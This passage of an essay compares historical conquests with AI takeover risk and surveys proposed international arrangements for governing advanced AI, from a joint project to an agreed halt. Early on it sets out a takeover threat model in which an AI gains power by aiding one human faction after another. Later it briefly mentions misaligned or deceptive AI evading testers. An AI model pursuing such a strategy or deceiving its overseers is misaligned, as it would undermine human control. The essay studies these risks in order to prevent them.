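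Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, uses these cases to argue that conquest is mostly a matter of persuading people to obey. A conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies and uses them in the next one. On this view, an AI starting out in one laboratory could take over without the godlike technology, or the strength to outmatch the rest of the world combined, that people often assume it would need.

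According to Kokotajlo, native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army, or about 49 for every Spaniard. Many, like the Tlaxcalans, were enemies of the Aztecs and had their own reasons to fight. The Spanish then ruled largely through local elites and existing systems of tribute, so they did not have to build a new state immediately.

The conquistadors' weapons were better but not overwhelming. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords. Many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. They were nearly wiped out several times. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo guessed before reading the detailed histories that armour, horses and steel weapons had all mattered more than guns, but he gave only a 20% chance that his exact ranking was right.

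Disease is the most common alternative explanation. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed a large part of its population, including the emperor. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the throne. Kokotajlo accepts that disease weakened the defenders but does not think it was essential, since it did not help Afonso. Yet Afonso's conquests were the most limited. The Portuguese held ports and sea routes, where their ships and cannon gave them a clear advantage, and left the large inland empires alone. None of the three cases shows a small force conquering a large empire that was free of both epidemic and civil conflict.

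The cases are also famous because they succeeded. When someone asked about failures, Kokotajlo estimated that perhaps six to twelve other expeditions wandered the Americas and found little before dying of starvation or other causes. The Americas had no other empires as large as the Aztec and Inca ones on which to test the idea.

The comparison suggests that an AI could gain power without an army of its own by helping one side in a human conflict with better strategy and weapons, then helping that side against its next enemy. It would have many conflicts to exploit in a world of hostile powers. Others might unite against it, as Europeans did against Napoleon, but that depends partly on whether they see it as the main threat. The Tlaxcalans, for example, joined Cortés because they feared the Aztecs more than the Spanish.

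Today's governments have better warning than the Aztecs, who knew nothing about Spain or its earlier conquests. People have discussed a possible AI takeover for decades, and governments can monitor the companies that build AI. But a government that believed its own AI was loyal might ignore the warnings and use it against a rival.

A private company has conquered a state in this way too. In 1757 Robert Clive of the English East India Company made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, a commander in the army of the ruler of Bengal, and won the Battle of Plassey when much of that army stood aside. The company soon controlled Bengal's taxes. The British government gradually brought the company under control but did not take over its Indian territories until 1858. The conquest makes Cotra's scenario of a company overpowering a state less far-fetched, though the company in that scenario would have to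 defy its own government rather than conquer a foreign country.

### Which features of AI have no precedent?

All these conquerors and great powers depended on people who could refuse to help. After the Second World War, American soldiers abroad protested until the government sped up their return. Cortés would have lost without the Tlaxcalans. Rome, the one power that did unite much of Europe, had to share the rewards of conquest. Koyama estimates that more than 5% of the Roman Republic's population served in its army in 225 BCE, when less than 1% was normal for farming societies. Rome raised this many soldiers by offering citizenship to outsiders and making alliance worthwhile for the Italian elites it had defeated.

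An actor with AI soldiers and workers would not need to offer such rewards. Past rulers sometimes tried to avoid depending on citizens by using slaves or mercenaries, but these soldiers could still rebel. In 1250 the Mamluks, Egypt's slave soldiers, overthrew the dynasty that had bought them. AI systems would remove this danger if they reliably obeyed, but not if they were misaligned.

AI is also easier to copy than a nuclear bomb. The United States needed vast factories to make its bombs, and in 1947 it added only four to its stockpile. A developer that has trained an AI that can do an intelligence analyst's work can run as many copies as its chips allow. A leader in AI could therefore put a breakthrough to use much faster than the Americans could after 1945.

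Its rivals could also copy the breakthrough faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and an official American account of it, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies. Even with this help, Soviet engineers had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium before they could test a bomb. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would need only enough chips to run it.

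The largest difference between AI and the historical analogies may be the speed of growth. Suppose two countries are identical except that one is four years ahead. If their economies grow by 4% a year, the leader's economy is 17% larger. If AI lets them double their output every year, the leader's economy is 16 times as large. Whole economies grew far more slowly than that in all four analogies, and Europe took centuries to pull ahead of China.

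Nuclear arsenals grew quickly, but the growth soon stopped giving either side much advantage. The American stockpile rose from 170 warheads in 1949 to a peak of 31,255 in 1967, according to NNSA's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2021). By then the Soviet Union could destroy American cities even after suffering an attack, so a few thousand more American warheads made little difference. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would similarly stop adding to a country's power. Nuclear weapons could still impose such a limit, because the leading country cannot safely conquer a country that can destroy its cities, even one with a sixteenth of its output.

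## What arrangements lie between one power and many?

If nuclear weapons keep even the strongest AI power from conquering its rivals, the rivals will need some way of living with one another. Several groups have proposed arrangements that would give people some of the safety of a single power without handing anyone the world. A good arrangement would slow a dangerous race, keep a few people from taking control, and survive if a member broke its promises. The proposals also differ in how much surveillance they need:

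| Proposal | Who could build the most advanced AI | What someone would have to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Joint project | One organisation owned mainly by democracies | Large training runs outside the project |
| Entente | Companies in democratic countries | Chip exports and rivals' progress |
| Defence first | Anyone | Very little |
| Shared shutdown | Companies in several countries | Research, and nearly all large data centres |
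| Halt | Nobody | Chips, training runs and researchers |

### A joint project that America leads but does not fully control

Intelsat, an international organisation, built the first global satellite communications network. When Intelsat began in 1964, the United States held about 61% of it. Under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar favour Intelsat as a model for developing AGI, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) works out the details.

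The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which host essential parts of the chip supply chain. Other countries could join later, including China. Members would forbid training runs above 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved them. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence.

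| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries that respect the project's limits | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Votes would be allocated by share, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need five other founders to agree, and any four founders could block a major decision.

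The founders' rule is more important. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. If they bought all 23% and those votes lapsed, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, and could win a two-thirds vote by itself. Yet the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits the founders' rule.

America's large share is deliberate. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that other countries can get most of the benefits of a joint project with a say in only a few decisions, and that Washington is more likely to accept an arrangement like that. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but a veto in the Security Council could block it. The drafters of the UN Charter gave five great powers that veto in 1945 to get them to join.

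The Charter's history also suggests that temporary arrangements can last longer than intended. The Charter provided for a conference to review its rules, but the members have never held one. Forethought's treaty would require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But amending the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could veto any change that reduced its power.

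The project would end the race among its members and could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment. But it would first speed up to get far enough ahead to pause safely, with training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought would gladly accept earlier AGI in return for more control over it. China might see only a hostile bloc hurrying towards superintelligence. Countries outside the project that avoided large training runs would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. All the doubts that Patell and Guest raise about American restraint would apply to that promise.

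The United States would be the member most able to defect, because half the data centres would be on its soil. Every founder would therefore have a kill switch for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. These protections would be serious if engineers could make them work. But the weights have to be usable wherever the model runs, so a government that controlled the building might copy them before anyone used a kill switch.

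Forethought supports the plan only tentatively. It worries that a bureaucratic project might fall behind or make incompetent decisions, and that regulated private companies might concentrate power less than such a project would. Others object to the goal itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody knows how to align such an AI, and an international body would not know either.

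### A coalition of democracies that keeps its lead

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a looser coalition in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Democracies would form an "entente" that secured the chip supply chain, kept advanced chips from adversaries and used its lead in AI to gain military superiority. It would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported it. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to do the same than to keep competing.

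Democracies could start the entente at once because it does not require an agreement with China, and export controls on chips are already a partial version of it. Democracies would need to track chips and spy on rivals, but not inspect everyone's data centres. The greater risk from surveillance is domestic, because a coalition with overwhelming AI could use it to spy on its own citizens.

Amodei discussed this danger in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He lists four tools of repression: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI that gives strategic advice. He would forbid democracies from using mass surveillance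 and personalised propaganda on their own people. He finds it harder to set limits on weapons and strategic advice, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. With these two, he mainly fears that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began to test these limits within weeks. The Decoder reports that critics had already pointed to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps American immigration authorities track migrants.

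In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente strategy is against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of China. He thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner of the race would probably lose control of what it had built.

The entente still involves a race. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*, Amodei wants democracies to outpace autocracies and still be careful, but they can be careful only while their lead lasts. If China is three months behind, a pause of more than three months loses the lead. The entente also offers little protection against its strongest member. All three leading AI companies are American, and the allies would have no votes or kill switches. They could withhold chip-making machines, which would hurt America's next generation of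 data centres but would not stop the ones already running.

Amodei also wants autocracies weakened from the inside, which would make it harder to convince them that they can safely accept the coalition's terms. Later in 2026, he wrote that transparency laws and chip export controls were "not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible.

### Could better defences make a central power unnecessary?

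Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to avoid choosing a leader. In 2023 he proposed "d/acc", under which society would speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* accepts that many powers could spread dangerous technology and fall into multipolar traps, where competition leaves everyone worse off. But it argues that people have paid too little attention to the dangers of a single organisation dominating AI. Ambitious people would fight to control that organisation, and the most ruthless might win. It would be an obvious target for hackers and for a rival's first strike. It would also have fewer people testing its AI than a whole society would, so a deceptive system would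 be more likely to fool it.

One of the essay's examples is seL4, a small program at the core of some secure computer systems. Each part of such a system can reach only the memory and devices it has explicit permission to use, and mathematicians have proved that seL4 enforces this separation, so a hacker who takes over one part does not gain control of the rest. DARPA, the American military's research agency, had attackers try to break into autonomous vehicles protected this way, and the vehicles withstood the attack.

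AI could also help many independent actors cooperate. People's AI agents could look for deals among millions of strangers and negotiate them cheaply. If the agents could read one another's code, each could check in advance that the others would keep their word. That might let competitors avoid some situations where competition leaves them all worse off, without needing a central authority. Such checks would work less well between governments, since no government could be sure that the code it read was the code its rival was running.

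Defence first needs the least surveillance of all the proposals and does the most to prevent rule by a few, provided that many people have good AI. It doesn't rely on a treaty that someone could break, but it also doesn't slow the race. Scher and colleagues add that some new weapons, possibly including biological ones, may always be cheaper to use than to stop. Even where defence wins in the end, attackers may have a head start. For example, AI that can break into a power station may exist before anyone has used AI to secure every power station.

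In 2025 Buterin suggested a fallback in case defences come too late, which was to build large-scale AI chips that stop working unless several international bodies renew their permission every week. The permission would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use it to favour some chip owners over others.

### Data centres that a rival can switch off

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposed giving each great power a switch for the other's computers. The detailed scenario describes what its six authors think should happen. Their previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in disaster, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *AI 2040*'s "Plan A", the United States and China agree to prevent a rapid intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

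Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the plan, explains it in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Developers would publish how they train their AI, so companies in several countries could catch up. Each country would regulate its own companies, and all the others could check what those companies were doing.

Each great power would also put its new data centres where the other could destroy them with little loss of life. The United States might build in Mongolia, and China might build in Canada. American chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same messages from the United States. The deal is therefore a milder form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the two powers agree in advance on how each could sabotage the other.

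Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that monitoring would add only 0.1–1% to the cost of a new centre. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo would expect about a 15% chance of catastrophe.

The plan slows the race while it holds, but it makes a breakdown more dangerous. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so one hundredfold increase makes it about 25 times as fast and two make it about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033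 and about 14 hours in 2040.

A country would then have hours to notice that its rival was cheating and decide what to do. It might well do nothing. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from launching nuclear attacks could also stop them from enforcing the deal under Plan A, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy, or the cheat could quickly rebuild.

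China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, China has 20% of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35%. Both keep some chips in storage, beyond each other's reach, and the United States has ten times as much computing power stored as China. Carrying out the threat would leave both countries with only their stored chips, so China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much.

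*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the opposite worry, that China might destroy everyone's data centres on purpose because its economy depended on them less. It also criticises the plan for lacking a procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, when the two countries disagree about a new training method, their presidents shout at each other and bargain until one gives way. A reply defending the plan invites better ideas and argues that even this would be an improvement on the present.

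Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but AI systems could then wreck the economy by mistake. Forethought also suggests stopping the construction of chips and data centres first and letting software improve slowly, so that less computing power is available if the deal collapses.

A different 2026 proposal would give more than two countries the power to shut AI projects down. An international organisation would gather most advanced chips in a few remote sites, and perhaps 30% of its member states could vote to shut a site down. With ten members, any three could do so, which means eight would have to conspire to protect a dangerous project. One hostile member could not switch everything off alone. Members could still bomb a site as a last resort. The drawback is that the organisation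 would monitor all communication between its AI systems and the outside world.

Plan A needs almost as much monitoring. Governments would have physical access to nearly all AI use, when people would rely on AI for business, politics and much of their private lives. The plan allows some computing on which companies keep no record of what users ask. But *Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that the full guarantee would cover at most the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips worldwide, against 100 billion with no such protection, a ratio of one to a million. The plan's defenders reply that a much larger private share would also work, and that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or governments controlled AI in secret. The second point seems right, but a government that liked being able to see how people use AI would have little reason to enlarge the private share.

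### An agreed halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues, who work there, have drafted a treaty under which nobody would build it for as long as necessary, possibly for decades. People could go on using existing AI. New training would face these limits:

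- Up to 10²² operations, developers need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, they must report their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve.
- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. If each chip does 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations, so small hidden clusters would pose little danger at first. But if training methods kept improving at the recent pace for two more years, the same chips could then train an equally capable model in just over five months. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers too, because those could also train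 dangerous models.

The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues call this regrettable but necessary. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and governments would check on them through interviews, informants and intelligence work. This would burden a small group much more than any of the other proposals would, but it wouldn't restrict most people's use of AI. *AI 2040 transparency plan* adds that if nobody does large-scale research, inspectors can rely on declarations and physical visits and don't need digital access to companies' algorithms.

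A halt is the most direct way to end the race, but it has to be global. Scher and colleagues estimate that if America stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If America and China both stopped but did not restrain anyone else, another country might catch up in a couple of years. To bring in other countries, America and China could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose economic sanctions if that failed. In an emergency, the treaty described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) would also allow narrow cyberattacks or military strikes on a project trying to build superintelligence.

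Critics fear that such powers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues admit the risk but think the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence. A halt would prevent that, but an existing government could still misuse today's AI. A council of two countries that could close any data centre on Earth would also already have some of the powers of a singleton.

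The treaty is most vulnerable to defection by either of those two countries. Their Executive Council must approve surprise inspections unanimously, so each could apparently block an inspection of itself, though each could still spy on the other. The Soviet Union similarly wanted to keep its veto over atomic matters in 1946. A country could also leave on 12 months' notice, during which it would have to help the others make sure it could not build superintelligence. A government that had decided to build it would be unlikely to cooperate, and it could restart development quickly because the treaty leaves existing chips in use. If countries had destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of today's AI.

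In a discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader proposed a stricter ban that would forbid researchers to share new discoveries about AI and permanently station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant asked what would happen if the laboratories found a way to build superintelligence with very few chips. Both governments would then know the method, and either could use it in secret. The deal would survive only if each government feared misaligned AI so much that it refused to build superintelligence even when it thought the other might. A reply from the scenario's side called a halt a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

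Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before AI can automate much of AI research, because after that governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 suggests that AI is already speeding up that research considerably, so a halt agreed now would probably need more surveillance than the draft describes.

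### How far have governments and companies moved?

When Scher and colleagues published their proposed agreement in a conference volume in July 2026, they still saw no political will for it. The other treaty-based proposals are hardly further along.

In April 2026 OpenAI published principles that address the concentration of power, but it can rewrite them without asking anyone. A promise to other signatories, such as the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, would be harder to drop quietly. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

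The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two of the three companies with the strongest models therefore signed and one did not, which leaves the race between them much as it was. The absence of the two governments matters more, because neither a halt nor Plan A can work without both. Shared alerts could still be a start, since MIRI's path to a treaty also begins with limited exchanges of information, though between the United States and China.

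On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). If they took the whole year, they would finish in November 2027. The AI Futures Project expects AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).
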